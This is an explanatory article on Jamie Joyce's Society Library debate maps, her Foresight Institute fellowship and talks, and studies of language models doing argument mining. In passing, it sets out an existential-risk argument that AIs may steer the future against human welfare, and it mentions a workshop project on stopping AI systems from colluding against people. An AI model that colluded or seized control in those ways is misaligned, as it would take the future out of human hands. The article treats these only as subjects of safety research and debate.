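# Jamie Joyce's Foresight Institute fellowship and talks on AI-assisted sensemaking

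## Joyce's 2022 fellowship and the Society Library's debate maps

Jamie Joyce is the founder and executive director of the Society Library, a US nonprofit that collects the arguments people make about public issues and organizes them into debate maps. A debate map links questions to the positions people take on them, and each position to the arguments, claims and evidence for and against it. It is a tool for sensemaking, which means working out, alone or together, what is going on and what the arguments about it are. In 2022 Joyce became a fellow of the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promotes ambitious technologies. She spoke at a Foresight workshop in 2023, and by July 2024 she had a Foresight grant to use AI agents to map approaches to AI safety.

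Joyce came to this work from international development. She oversaw 30 projects in more than 20 countries and represented an NGO at the United Nations, according to the Foresight Institute's short biography, *Jamie Joyce*. She also launched Democracy's Library, a department of the Internet Archive, according to the podcast notes for You Are Not So Smart's *How one organization is attempting to end analysis paralysis* (2024). The department gathers government documents that are otherwise scattered across hundreds of websites and archives.

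The Society Library's full name is the Benjamin Franklin Society Library. Joyce, posting on Hacker News as JamieTheJoyce in *Mapping policy issues with debate graphs*, traced the idea to Franklin's autobiography, which describes the Junto, a debating club that went on to create the first public subscription library in the United States. Idealist's directory listing, *The Society Library*, lists the mission as archiving humanity's ideas, ideologies and world-views for future generations. But in *Jamie Joyce on The Society Library*, a December 2022 episode of the podcast The Jim Rutt Show, Joyce said the staff stick to human rights, resource management and international policy.

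The Foresight Institute says it was founded in 1987 to support technologies too ambitious for legacy institutions. Its fellowship lasts one year. The first class, in 2017, had ten fellows, according to Foresight's *2017 Foresight Fellows Announced in Molecular Machines, Space, Longevity, Artificial Intelligence* (2017). By 2022 there were 40, twice as many as the year before. The Foresight Institute's *2022 Progress Update* (2022) lists their benefits as mentorship hours, paid travel to Foresight's workshops, and stipends to attend its annual Vision Weekend. It mentions in-house grants for fellows' research proposals only as a plan for 2023. The fellowship therefore offered Joyce contacts and an audience, but probably little money for mapping.

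The episode page of The Jim Rutt Show lists Joyce as a "2022 Collective Intelligence Fellow". Collective intelligence is a group's ability to know or decide things better than its members could separately. Foresight's 2022 report lists her among the fellows without that title, and mentions her in connection with a seminar on decentralised science, a movement to fund and share research outside the usual institutions.

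She also took part in Foresight's Intelligent Cooperation group, which began as a monthly meeting about a book in progress by Allison Duettmann, Mark Miller and Christine Peterson. By 2022 it covered AI, machine learning, distributed computing, quantum computing and cryptography. The Foresight Institute's *Intelligent Cooperation Intro* invites people who work on decentralised technologies for cooperation. Joyce was one of ten fellows who gave updates at the 2022 launch meeting, according to the institute's *Intelligent Cooperation Launch 2022* (2022). That summary has a line each on what several mentors and other guests said, but it gives only the fellows' names. Joyce explained her method at greatest length on the Rutt podcast.

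### How the Society Library makes a debate map

The staff begin with what they call a topic flyover, in which they survey an issue and note its largest topics. For nuclear energy, these included waste, safety, economics and how long a reactor takes to build. They then collect material on each topic, break it down, find subtopics, and repeat the process for those.

In the interview excerpts in *Jamie Joyce and The Society Library* (2022), Joyce mentions source material as varied as books, scholarly articles, government and industry reports, documentaries, TikTok and Twitter. The staff also built their own search engines to keep one political side's press from supplying most of the input. These engines pull from sources that probably lean one way or the other.

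They extract claims from this material. A claim is a single statement that someone can support or dispute, so one paragraph of an opinion piece may contain several. Analysts then take the exact opposite of a claim and steelman it, which means stating it in its strongest form before judging it. Joyce told The Jim Rutt Show that they borrowed this devil's advocacy from a CIA primer on analytic technique. It guards against a one-sided map and reveals arguments that the first round of collecting missed.

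Next, the analysts group the claims by topic, and they settle the wording of the questions only after that. They wait because any question excludes whatever is irrelevant to it, so a team that chose its question first would discard material before examining it. For example, a team that began by asking whether a power plant should stay open or close would have nowhere to put a proposal to convert the plant into something else.

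Each question branches into the positions people take on it, and each position into the arguments for and against it. An argument breaks down into claims, including the premises its conclusion relies on. Every claim can have its own arguments for and against, so the nesting has no fixed depth. Joyce counts more than 20 kinds of link between nodes in *Your Attempt To Refute Argument Maps Will Not Work*, a later reply to the blogger Scott Alexander that she had the AI model Claude rewrite in Alexander's style. One node can support, refute, qualify or presuppose another, or make it less probable. The "qualifies" link is useful because many real objections amount to "yes, but only if".

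Readers can also open a claim to see the quotation it came from and a link to a copy of the source in the Internet Archive. When the same claim appears in several sources, the analysts list all the quotations under one node. The node can also include plainer and more technical wordings of the claim, and videos or images that express it.

Joyce likes Wikipedia and edits it, but thinks summary prose is the wrong format for a political dispute. A phrase such as "evidence suggests" leaves out how much evidence there is, who produced it, by what method, and whether anyone has reproduced it. In a map, each of those can be a separate entry that a reader can inspect and dispute, though this makes the map bulky.

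### Diablo Canyon and the climate collection

The one large map the Society Library had published by the end of 2022 shows how much bulk is involved. It covers the debate over Diablo Canyon, California's last remaining nuclear power plant. Pacific Gas & Electric's (PG&E) 1966 proposal for the plant split the Sierra Club, then the most powerful environmental group in the country. As High Country News' *The divide over Diablo* recounts, the club's director, David Brower, wanted to keep industry off an undisturbed stretch of coast. Its board president, William Siri, argued that one big plant there would keep coal plants and dams out of wildlands. Both men were arguing for conservation, so listing environmentalists on one side and industry on the other would have misdescribed the dispute from the start.

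In 2022 the plant's two reactors were due to shut down in 2024 and 2025. A modest grant paid the Society Library to map a single question: what should happen to the plant? The analysts found nine positions. Joyce named six of them on the podcast:

- close it on schedule
- close it immediately
- keep it open
- keep it open only as a polygeneration facility (one that makes other products besides electricity)
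- turn it into a different type of reactor
- keep it open, but only if PG&E doesn't run it

A yes-or-no poll would count the last of these positions as a vote for "open", though the people who hold it may distrust the operator as much as any opponent of the plant does. The map is most useful for showing that difference. It lists about 5,000 arguments under the nine positions, covering economics, safety, politics, the environment and ethics.

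Joyce later gave a more exact count of 5,862 arguments, claims and pieces of evidence, drawn from more than 5,000 references in roughly 8,000 hours of research. The two totals may not cover quite the same things, since the later one explicitly includes claims and evidence. Mapping the debate over this one power plant took about 80 minutes per entry, or about four years of full-time work for one person. By December 2022 Joyce was already looking for ways to automate the job. On the podcast she described the map as the first collection the staff had taken from end to end and published, but in the later post she described it as unfinished because work stopped when the grant ran out. Both descriptions can be true if "end to end" means that the map has every layer from question down to source, and "unfinished" means that there was more to put in each layer.

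For the climate collection, by contrast, the analysts had outlined a whole national debate but had not filled it in. They had found 278 subtopics that Americans argue about. Joyce told The Jim Rutt Show that all the claims, which she put in the hundreds of thousands, fit under six questions: what climate change is, whether it is happening, what causes it, what its impact is, why the debate has lasted so long, and what people could or should do about it. None of this was public in December 2022. Joyce said a great deal of work remained because the analysts still had to trace the arguments to the underlying data.

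There is some reason to think the six questions emerged from the material. An earlier fundraising page, the Society Library's *Great American Debate*, framed the same subject around four questions: whether climate change is happening, whether humans cause it, how serious it is and what to do. The later list adds what the term means and why people are still arguing, and both seem like questions a team would think to ask only after reading a lot of the argument. But the other four were there from the beginning. Questions as general as "what is it?", "what causes it?" and "what should we do?" would also cover most claims about nearly any public problem, so the fact that the claims fit the questions neatly is weaker evidence than it sounds.

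The Diablo Canyon map can't settle the matter because its question came with the grant. Joyce considers it very important to let the questions come out of the claims, but outsiders could not yet check that step on a large published map.

Joyce intends the 5,862 entries for people who have to make a decision, such as a city council member with an upcoming vote, rather than for casual readers. The Society Library makes what it calls decision-making models for councils. In the *Jamie Joyce and The Society Library* excerpts, Joyce explains that the user goes through the arguments one at a time and casts a small vote on each. The model then adds up the votes by dimension, such as economics or environmental effects, to show where the user stands on each, and arrives at an overall decision. The aim is to put the council member's weighing of the arguments in writing, where bias and errors in logic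 are easier to spot.

### Does mapping every view create false equivalence?

The Society Library's written virtues, which You Are Not So Smart reproduces, include a commitment to "actively seek out fringe, isolated, or distant ideas and opinions". Asked about a hypothetical collection on the Earth, Joyce said it would certainly include the flat-Earth case. She also gives an example of when this approach was useful. In March 2020, the analysts working on COVID-19 picked up hydroxychloroquine and ivermectin as small, obscure ideas, well before both became major political topics in the United States. This is a good argument for collecting widely if the goal is to anticipate a society's debates, though it has no bearing on whether the drugs worked.

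Critics on Twitter accused the platform of false equivalence, objecting that setting such views beside well-supported ones gives them weight they haven't earned. In response, the organisation replaced its promise of equal "inquiry" into all points of view with a promise of equal "scrutiny". Joyce replied more fully on The Jim Rutt Show. Each claim appears with the arguments against it, which are attached to the same node. The analysts will not mark a claim true or false, but they do label claims for which they looked for evidence and found none, claims nobody has yet checked, and claims too vague or too large for them to check. They also invert and steelman claims from every side. The organisation publishes its policies, including one on this objection, as documents open to public comment.

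This is a decent answer for patient readers. Someone who works down through the flat-Earth position will find the counterarguments and see where it lacks evidence. But the top level of a map of the Earth's shape would show two answers side by side, and a reader who stops there will get the impression the critics complain about.

Steelmanning doesn't help with this, and may make it worse. It is a sensible check on analysts who lean towards the conventional view, but it also means that trained researchers spend hours building a better case for a fringe position than its own supporters ever made. Readers then have to rely on the labels to judge how much weight the position deserves, and some labels are more useful than others. "We looked and found nothing" is informative if the reader knows how hard anyone looked, but "Nobody has checked this yet" gives no evidence either way.

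The labels also depend on the people who apply them. In the *Jamie Joyce and The Society Library* excerpts, Joyce concedes that staff still make choices when they classify, tag and steelman. She points to 22 methods for countering their own bias, and hoped eventually to have a second group, open to the public, do the same work in parallel. On the podcast she described a similar plan to have several people label the same material independently and compare the results. Both plans would provide real checks, but they were still ambitions in 2022.

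One alternative is Wikipedia's policy of giving each view space according to its standing in reliable sources. Wikipedia co-founder Larry Sanger objects that well-informed people disagree about which views are significant and which sources are reliable, so deciding reliability in advance means taking a side. His objection is strong for live political disputes but much weaker for the shape of the Earth. Similarly, Joyce's refusal to rule on truth is a minor drawback when people disagree mostly about values, but a significant one when one answer is better supported.

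So her reply addresses the charge that the maps hide the difference between strong and weak views, but not the charge about first impressions. One could test whether readers misjudge how well supported each position is by showing people a map with and without its labels and asking them. Joyce told Rutt she was keen to measure whether the collections reduce polarisation, but she had no results to offer. The climate collection was a harder case than Diablo Canyon, because five of its six questions were about matters of fact, while what to do with a power plant is largely a question of priorities. In December 2022 the public could not yet see the climate collection.

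## The 2023 talk on applying debate maps to AI safety

In July 2023 Joyce proposed applying the same method to AI safety, the field that tries to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. She made the proposal at Foresight's Intelligent Cooperation workshop, a two-day meeting at the Internet Archive in San Francisco. The institute had invited sixty researchers, engineers and funders to discuss whether cryptography and computer security could help people cooperate with each other and with AIs (Duettmann, Peterson and Miller, *2023 Intelligent Cooperation Workshop*, 2023).

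Foresight published the recording online as *Bridging to the Gap to the Security Field*, with a one-paragraph summary. (The workshop report's contents page has "Bridging the Gap", presumably the intended wording.) Despite the title, the summary is about AI safety and doesn't mention computer security. Foresight writes that Joyce introduced "comprehensive collective intelligence", or mapping social and political issues through collective reasoning. It describes the Society Library's usual method, in which analysts break arguments into premises that lead to a conclusion, and says that displaying the debate helps users gain expertise efficiently. Foresight lists as benefits that knowledge accumulates and that new researchers learn the field faster. It lists as difficulties "generating chain of thought reasoning from natural language" and "semantically linking premises".

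The Society Library had already begun an AI safety map by then. In a post on the forum LessWrong, *Society Library seeking contributions for canonical AI Safety debate map* (2023), Filmer reported that the organization was asking experts for papers, articles, positions and even group chats it should know about. The request for group chats makes sense because much of the field's reasoning is never published in journals.

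*Resources for AI Alignment Cartography*, an earlier post, addressed the same need. It aimed to reduce "research debt", the extra work newcomers face when earlier researchers leave their ideas scattered or badly explained. The author suspected that people in the field agree on most premises and would benefit from locating the cruxes, the few points on which their disagreement depends. If so, a map would be worth making just to show how few premises are disputed. The author presented this as an intuition and invited readers to challenge it.

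### An AI safety claim in map form

*Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, by the AI research group AI Impacts, sets out one of the field's standard arguments as a series of steps. The map below is an illustration based on that argument and does not come from Joyce's talk. Its evidence and objection draw on Foresight's summary of a talk by Jan Leike of OpenAI at the same workshop.

- **Claim:** AIs will mostly control the future, and will steer it against human welfare.
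  - **Premise 1:** People will build AI systems that pursue goals on their own.
  - **Premise 2:** People won't work out how to give these systems goals compatible with human welfare.
    - **Evidence:** Leike said that current alignment techniques won't scale to superintelligence.
    - **Objection:** Better techniques may arrive in time. Leike was optimistic that a focused effort could solve the problem.
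  - **Premise 3:** These systems will be highly competent, and so will gain the power to achieve their goals.

A newcomer can see at once that the argument needs all three premises. Someone who gives each premise an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give all three together only about 51%. The claim itself may have a different probability, since other arguments may support it too, but the calculation shows how much confidence can fall over a few steps that each seem likely.

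The newcomer can also see that the evidence for premise 2 is one expert's judgement about techniques that existed in 2023, while the premise is about everything people will ever try. The objection applies to that gap. It doesn't dispute premise 1, premise 3, or what Leike said about current techniques. In a long forum thread, a reader could easily think that Leike had accepted or rejected the whole argument.

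The layout also makes missing premises easier to notice. The argument seems to need a fourth, that people won't be able to take back control once they have lost it. A new researcher who notices this gap has a question to work on. A map could plausibly speed up learning this way, although Foresight's summary includes no test of whether it does.

### What Joyce expected from language models

Joyce had been more optimistic about the first difficulty in December 2022, seven months before the talk. Speaking on The Jim Rutt Show shortly after ChatGPT came out, she said that people struggle to string premises together but that this "seems to be no problem for AI". A volunteer had been prompting a model to do parts of the Society Library's method, and she thought the model did them extremely well.

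Foresight doesn't explain why the same task was a challenge by July. Joyce may have been talking about two different tasks. One is writing a chain of premises to support a given conclusion, which ChatGPT was already good at in 2022. The other, which a debate map requires, is recovering the chain that a particular author relied on from prose that leaves out many of the steps. A model could be good at the first task and bad at the second.

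In 2022, Joyce already objected to "some AI doing the debate behind the scenes". She told Rutt that many of the questions people type into a search engine or chatbot are broad and debatable, but people get back a single answer, as if the matter were settled. She wanted to give them a menu of the answers others have reached, with the arguments and evidence for each. She thought this mattered most for questions about what people ought to do, where the answer depends on values as well as facts.

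Rutt objected that if a claim comes with seven papers, someone has to read all seven to find out which one matters, and that choosing the right one is part of an academic writer's job. Joyce replied that readers could filter and sort the references, or ignore them and keep reading. That works for readers who only want the gist, but those who need to know which paper to trust still have to read all seven, so Rutt was right that there is room for both approaches.

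Her other reservation was about data. Groups building language models had asked her for the kind of government documents that Democracy's Library gathers, and she inferred that they didn't have them. If so, a model could answer fluently without having seen the reports that contain the accurate information. Models can now search the web for documents, but that doesn't help with a report buried in an agency's archive or, in AI safety, an argument made in a private chat.

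For these reasons, she expected that there "most likely will always be humans in the loop". By July 2024, the Society Library was creating AI models to collect and model arguments from different points of view, according to You Are Not So Smart.

### Getting the premises out of the prose

Researchers have since built systems that do much of what Joyce described. Pirozelli, Rocha and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM-Based System for Argument Mining*, start from the observation that language models still struggle to turn a text into an argument map in one pass. The models lose track of the overall structure, and the task is vague because the same argument can reasonably be represented in several ways.

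Their system therefore works in stages. The model first lists the parts of the text that belong to the argument, merges those that repeat each other, and rewrites each one so that it makes sense alone. It then picks out the main conclusion and works backwards, identifying which parts support or attack that conclusion, then which parts support or attack those, and so on. It can't reuse a part it has already placed, which prevents circular reasoning. In a later stage, the model identifies premises that the author assumed but never stated. Joyce had expected something like this, telling Rutt that because a model takes one prompt and gives one answer, people would have to combine many components to get a full map that records where everything came from.

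One of their examples argues that a teacher will have to pass every student, because students who fail will drop out and the college's board doesn't want to lose their fees. The system added the unstated premises that the board will act to stop students from failing and that the teacher has to do what the board wants. The second premise is the obvious place to attack the argument. Recovering unstated premises like this is probably the most useful thing a model can do for a debate map.

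But the same stage can produce premises too trivial to record, so somebody has to filter them. Pirozelli and colleagues checked the system by hand on arguments from a textbook and ran it on standard datasets. They call its reconstructions adequate and its performance on the datasets reasonable. Textbook arguments are usually short and are chosen for their clear structure, so a long blog post about AI risk is a much harder test.

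### Labelling support and attack

More data exist on the next step, in which the model decides how two statements relate. *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (Pietroń, Tomski and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could tell if an argument was for or against a thesis. It used two collections that people had already labelled. UKP has more than 25,000 sentences from online comments on eight controversial topics, including nuclear energy, and many of the sentences aren't arguments. Args.me comes from debate websites, and everything in it is either for or against a thesis.

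The best model, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, was right 78.0% of the time on UKP and 91.9% on Args.me. This is far better than guessing, since always answering "not an argument" on UKP would be right about 56% of the time, and always answering "for" on Args.me a little over 60%. Still, on a map as large as the Diablo Canyon map, which has 5,862 entries, these error rates would produce between about 475 and 1,300 wrong labels.

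That range is only a rough guide. GPT-5.2 is no longer among the strongest models, and newer ones may make fewer mistakes. Some of the answers counted as mistakes may also be reasonable readings, since the people who labelled UKP didn't always agree. On the other hand, sorting arguments into for and against is much easier than choosing among the more than 20 kinds of link that Joyce counts.

Pietroń and colleagues also found that the models had trouble with implicit criticism, complex arguments, and matching an argument to the specific claim it was about. The models' answers changed with the wording of the prompt, too. Asking the same question in four ways and combining the answers typically improved the scores by 2% to 8%. This practical fix resembles Joyce's plan to have several people label the same material independently.

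*LLM-based Argument Mining meets Argumentation and Description Logics* (2026) also reports that a model simply prompted for links tended to be misled by surface wording. Of the attacks the model reported, 17.75% had speakers attacking their own arguments, which people rarely do in a debate. That figure fell to 7.17% when the researchers also used the probabilities the model gave to each possible answer. Their method also cut the share of reported supports that linked different speakers, from 14.93% to 1.08%. It is less clear that this is an improvement, because opponents do sometimes concede a point and a debate map should record it when they do.

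The results on unfamiliar subjects are more encouraging for the Society Library, which starts on a new subject with each map. In *Evaluating LLM-Driven Summarisation of Parliamentary Debates with Computational Argumentation* (2026), three people with expertise in EU politics labelled 481 pairs of arguments from European Parliament debates as support, attack or neither. On new data, large reasoning models with no special training on the task beat smaller models trained for it. Specially trained models do best on the standard datasets, but *From Argument Components to Graphs* (2026) notes that it is hard to trace why they assigned a particular link. That would be a serious drawback in a map meant to let readers check everything.

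### Recognising the same premise in different words

The second difficulty in Foresight's summary, "semantically linking premises", includes recognising when two people have made the same point in different words. This happens often in AI safety. AI Impacts made a spreadsheet, *A mapping of claims about AI risk*, to match claims that different writers express in different terms. The group warns that the matched claims are closely related but not exactly equivalent. Some entries are steps in an argument, while others are items in a list of problems.

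The example above shows why it is hard to decide which claims to merge. An analyst who merges "current alignment techniques won't scale to superintelligence" with "people won't work out how to give AI systems compatible goals" because they seem to express the same worry will credit Leike with a view he didn't hold. But if an analyst separates two claims that do mean the same thing, readers of one won't see objections to the other, and the map will repeat the same debate in different places.

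Scale is also a problem, because checking every entry on the Diablo Canyon map against every other would take about 17 million comparisons. A sensible way to reduce that number is to sort the material into topics first and compare only within each topic, as Joyce's analysts do by hand. *Guided Sensemaking* (2026) reports that Bhatia and Sukthankar similarly used language models to group comments from Polis, an online platform for collecting opinions, by topic and then generate the positions. The risk of sorting first is that two identical premises end up under different topics and no one compares them.

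Pietroń and colleagues write that automated methods often struggle to tell whether two arguments express the same viewpoint. But the two works they cite for this are from 2017 and 2019, before ChatGPT, so the claim isn't much of a guide to current models. Pirozelli and colleagues' system merges paraphrases, but only within a single text, where the author's vocabulary is fairly consistent. Neither study measures how well a current model can match premises across hundreds of documents by different writers, which an AI safety map would require. The second difficulty therefore looks more serious than the first, or at least less tested.

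The case for keeping people involved therefore still holds, though for a different reason than in 2022. Models can now do most of the steps, but they make enough errors that someone has to review the result. *GroundWork* (2026) goes further and argues that users should keep control of the reasoning while the model helps build and revise the parts of the argument. That view would apply even if the models made no errors.

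### Forethought's tools for better reasoning

*Design sketches for a more sensible world*, a 2026 article created partly by the research organisation Forethought, makes a broader argument for this kind of work. It argues that people are developing AI very fast with little idea of what will happen, so a good outcome would be partly luck. It says AI systems available soon could help people reason and coordinate, and encourages developers to start building tools for this now. One proposal, provenance tracing, would let anyone who sees a claim see where it came from and how robust it is. Joyce's maps already show where claims come from.

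Forethought and Joyce differ over how much the tool should judge. Forethought's proposals include automatic flags on sentences that are persuasive but misleading, warnings about people with a poor record on a topic, and forecasts of how likely something is. Joyce's analysts won't mark a claim true or false. She told Rutt that they also try not to judge an idea by its source. Her example was the conspiracy theorist Alex Jones, who might misstate something that still contains some truth. A warning based on Jones's record would discourage readers from looking for that truth.

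Forethought's approach is better suited to people in a hurry, who will see a warning beside an article but won't open a debate map. But it requires someone to decide what counts as misleading, and Joyce is trying to leave that decision to readers. The choice is harder in AI safety than in most fields because many premises depend on the judgement of a few experts. Joyce accepts that a speaker's reputation matters when it is the only evidence. Leike's statement about alignment techniques comes close to being such a case, and a reader weighing it would have good reason to want his track record as well as the map.

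## The 2023 working group, the questions it took up and the 2024 grant

On the second day of the 2023 workshop, participants worked on projects in seven groups. Joyce presented the project on automatically mapping rigorous discourse. Her co-presenters were Brendon Wong of Cosmic, who had given a talk on AI systems designed for safety, and Rob Luke, a data scientist at AE Studio who works on brain-computer interfaces.

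The group wanted AI to do what the Society Library's analysts had done by hand for Diablo Canyon. Foresight Institute's *Working Group 7*, a one-paragraph summary, gives the aim as making "deliberation and argument maps" from text, podcasts and videos. The group called the results deliberation graphs, which are debate maps stored as linked data that software can use. Foresight reports that the group had a proof of concept, existing staff who could start work, and a "proven methodology" that could make the maps more comprehensive and reliable. It doesn't explain what the proof of concept mapped or how anyone checked the result, so the claim that the methodology was proven is hard to evaluate.

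Podcasts and videos are harder to process than written sources because the software has to transcribe the speech, identify the speakers, and extract the claims of people who interrupt each other and change their minds halfway through. *Guided Sensemaking* reports that Lucas Anastasiou and Anna De Liddo have since done a simple version of this, using language models to turn meeting transcripts into simplified argument maps.

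### Four uses for a deliberation graph

Foresight lists four uses for the graphs: decision-making, knowledge reference, prediction markets and improving AI's logical reasoning. It doesn't explain these uses, but the structure of a graph suggests how each could work.

A graph is more useful than a written report for making decisions because software can follow its links. If council members found out that a cost estimate was ten years old, the software could list every argument that relies on it, including arguments under other topics, whereas with a report they would have to reread the whole document. The Society Library's decision-making models could then prompt users to vote again on only those arguments.

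A researcher using a graph as a reference work could look up every objection to a premise, or every claim that depends on one disputed paper, which an encyclopedia article doesn't allow. Editors would also have to correct a claim only once, because every argument that uses it would link to the same entry. This only works if the software recognises the claim when it is worded differently.

A prediction market lets people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. If a contract that pays $1 is trading at 30 cents, the traders think the chance is roughly 30%. A graph could show traders arguments they had overlooked, and some of its claims could become contracts, but only those that will turn out clearly true or false by some date. "Diablo Canyon will be running on 1 January 2030" would make a good contract, but "People won't work out how to give AI systems compatible goals" would not,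 because no one could settle it by a given date.

To improve AI's logical reasoning, developers could train a model on the graph's chains of premises and conclusions. They could also test the model by removing a premise and asking it to find the gap. Training is probably the weaker idea. A debate map records bad arguments as well as good ones, so a model trained on one would learn how people argue rather than how to argue well. If models also build the graphs, they will pass on mistakes such as labeling an attack as support. Tests would be safer, provided that people had checked the graphs first.

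### Complex arguments and reading levels

The group also discussed how complex arguments can be. Foresight writes that the tool can handle both simple and complex ones, but gives no examples. One common complication is that premises can support a conclusion either separately or only together.

Someone might argue that a town should close a bridge because it is in poor condition and because few people use it. If an inspection finds the bridge in good condition, the second reason still gives some support for closing it. Someone else might argue for closing it because it would collapse in a strong earthquake and a strong earthquake is likely. Disproving either premise defeats that argument. Both arguments join two premises with "and" to support one conclusion, so the software has to use their meaning to tell them apart. If it gets this wrong, the graph will show an objection weakening the argument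 far more or far less than it should.

The group's graph could also represent different wordings of a claim, such as a plain one for the public and a technical one for specialists. This suits a map that both council members and engineers will use, and the Society Library's handmade maps already put several wordings under one node.

Rewording a claim risks changing it. Someone might object to "nuclear waste stays dangerous for thousands of years" on the grounds that deep burial would keep the waste away from people. That objection doesn't dispute the more technical wording, "spent fuel contains plutonium-239, which has a half-life of about 24,000 years", but it will seem to if the two wordings share a node. A sensible check would be to ask whether every objection to one wording also applies to the other, and to split the node if it doesn't.

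### Should the graph include probabilities?

The group left probabilities out of its graph. According to Foresight, it did so because "maximizing relevant information and context" should come before judging how likely a claim is to be true. Duettmann and colleagues call this a "current exclusion" in the workshop report, so the group may have been open to adding probabilities later.

This order seems sensible because people who have seen half the arguments may change their estimate when they see the rest, and first estimates tend to stick. Somebody would also have to decide whose probabilities to record, which is awkward for an organisation that avoids ruling on truth.

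The arithmetic is a further obstacle, though Foresight doesn't mention it. If a claim depends on three premises, each either true or false, a full calculation requires the claim's probability under each of the eight combinations. With ten premises, there are 1,024 combinations. Shortcuts exist, but they rely on assumptions about how the premises interact, and those assumptions are often wrong. For example, ten articles that repeat the same study shouldn't count as ten independent pieces of evidence.

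Still, a decision-maker eventually needs some weights. Suppose a town council is considering a flood wall that costs $2 million and would prevent $50 million of damage if a major flood came during the wall's lifetime. One hydrologist puts the chance of such a flood at 1%, and another at 10%.

| Who is right | Chance of flood | Expected damage prevented | Worth $2 million? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First hydrologist | 1% | $0.5 million | No |
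| Second hydrologist | 10% | $5 million | Yes |

A map without weights would show both estimates, the methods behind them and the objections to each, but the council could read all of it and still not know how to vote. On these figures, the wall is worth building if the chance of a flood is above 4%. Assuming one of the two hydrologists is right, the council should build if it thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that the second is right. The decision depends on that judgement, which the map has no place to record.

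Rough probabilities would also help analysts decide what to research next. In this example, another week comparing the hydrologists' methods could change the decision, while another week on the exact price of concrete probably wouldn't. Analysts can't set priorities this way if they put off judging likelihoods until they have gathered everything. They may also never finish gathering, as happened with Diablo Canyon, and a council has to vote on a fixed date even if the map is unfinished.

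A reasonable compromise would be to keep probabilities out of the shared map and let each reader add their own in a separate layer. The software could then work out what follows from them. Two council members who disagreed about the wall might find that they differ only over the second hydrologist. The Society Library's decision-making models do part of this, but a single vote on an argument combines how likely it is to be true with how much it would matter if it were. In the flood example, the council needs both the probability (10%) and the stakes ($50 million).

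### How the workshop responded

Attendees could vote for the projects they found most promising. Duettmann and colleagues list three of the seven projects as "Project Proposal Winners", with Joyce's group listed first. The other two groups worked on personal AI assistants that protect privacy and on preventing AI systems from colluding against people. The workshop report doesn't include vote counts or indicate whether the order is a ranking.

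It doesn't include any audience questions or objections either, so there is no way to know whether anyone challenged the decision to leave out probabilities. The result suggests that a group who mostly worked on AI, security and cryptography liked the idea. But they were choosing among proposals, and nothing indicates that they had tried the tool.

Another group, on improving governance with little effort, also discussed deliberation tools. It considered how school boards, universities, the healthcare system and Wikipedia might use them, and was cautious about bringing AI into politics. One of its examples was Talk to the City, which groups people's statements by similarity and uses chatbots to help them discuss different viewpoints. Colleen McKenzie of the AI Objectives Institute had presented the tool in a talk.

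Talk to the City starts with what a particular group of people want and why, while a debate map collects arguments regardless of who makes them or how many people agree. A city could use Talk to the City to learn what its residents care about, and a debate map to check whether their reasons are sound.

### The 2024 grant

Foresight told the workshop's attendees about its new AI safety grant before the official launch and encouraged them to apply, possibly with the projects they had just been working on. By July 2024, it was describing Joyce as a recent grantee. In her project, "Mapping Approaches to AI Safety via Autonomous Research Agents and AI Automated Deliberation Mapping", she aimed to develop research agents, which are AI systems that search for, read and organise sources over many steps with little human direction. She also aimed to improve automated debate mapping, and to use both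 to explore the overlap between AI safety and neurotechnology.

The mapping half closely resembles the working group's proposal, though Foresight doesn't say that one led to the other. The research agents would take over the earlier stage of surveying a subject and collecting sources.

Neurotechnology was one of the grant programme's three original areas, along with computer security and cryptography, and safe interaction among many AI systems. In its appeal for more money on the funding platform Manifund, the Foresight Institute said that whole brain emulation, or running a copy of a brain as software, might produce an intelligence with human values simply because it was based on a human brain. If that technology came soon enough, it might reduce the danger from AI systems that don't share those values.

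Foresight also invited projects that mapped one of these areas or explored "why this area may not be impactful". A debate map would suit that task well because it could put objections next to the hopes they apply to. One could object, for example, that an emulated brain might inherit human faults along with human values, or that the technology might arrive too late to help.

Foresight doesn't appear to have published the amount of Joyce's grant. Foresight Institute's *AI Safety Grant RFP* (2025) gives a range of $10,000 to over $300,000 for the programme's earlier grants. Foresight's 2024 tax return shows no direct grant to the Society Library. Siviq's *The Foresight Institute*, which reproduces data from the return, lists 11 other US organisations that received grants that year, and the 11 amounts add up exactly to the $778,845 that Foresight reported giving to US organisations.

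The same return lists $93,500 in grants to unnamed individuals in the US. If Foresight paid Joyce personally in 2024, she received at most that much. It could also have paid her in another year, or through one of the listed organisations. Spread over the roughly 8,000 hours of research behind the Diablo Canyon map, $93,500 would come to less than $12 an hour, so a project on that budget would have had to rely mostly on software.

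No map, software or report from the project appears to be public. Foresight Institute's *Secure AI Grant* page does not list Joyce among its grantees, but it also omits Keenan Pepper and Abhinav Singh, whose funded projects Foresight was publicising at about the same time as hers. Her absence is therefore weak evidence of how the project went. The programme's current terms require grantees to report their spending and progress to Foresight, which may therefore know of unpublished results. The July 2024 podcast notes from You Are Not So Smart link to a Society Library analysis of AI debates but do not connect it to the grant.

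Foresight's funding aims have since moved closer to Joyce's kind of project. It launched the grant programme in August 2023, planning to give about $1 million a year. In the first months it funded ten projects for a total of $440,000 but lacked the money for 12 more that it thought deserved support. In November 2024, the Foresight Institute (2024) added automating research and forecasting as a fourth funding area and gave the annual budget as $1.5 million to $2 million. Foresight Institute's *November 2024 Newsletter* (2024) mentioned AI-enabled research on scientific literature as an example of the work Foresight wanted.

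The Foresight Institute later called for proposals for open-source research agents that could do tasks such as reading papers, with about $5 million a year to give. Its *Grants* page now also lists epistemics, the study of how people work out what is true. Joyce's project would fit these newer areas better than neurotechnology. But Foresight attributed the 2024 change to developments in the field and didn't mention her, and many other people were building research agents by then.

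### Similar systems in 2025 and 2026

*Guided Sensemaking*, a 2026 design for classrooms and civic discussion, divides the work differently from Joyce's group by having people write all the arguments themselves. A facilitator posts a question, each participant drafts an answer, and an AI agent asks about gaps and unstated assumptions. A second agent turns the draft into a personal map, which changes as the participant revises. A third agent adds the submitted answer to a shared map, merging nearly identical claims but keeping links to the original posts. Like Joyce's analysts, the agents are "not judges of correctness", according to a *Guided Sensemaking* poster.

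The worked example shows why people still need to check the maps. A student writes that collaborative documents "can be very confusing, especially spreadsheets with many rows and columns". The second agent records this as "Collaborative editing is confusing" and gives information overload as the reason. It drops "can be" and the mention of spreadsheets, so the student appears to hold a much broader view. The student can see the map and correct it before submitting. Podcast guests whose words an AI maps would not have that chance, so the working group's approach needs someone else to catch mistakes.

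This example is the only demonstration in *Guided Sensemaking*, which leaves tests of learning, bias and larger discussions to future work.

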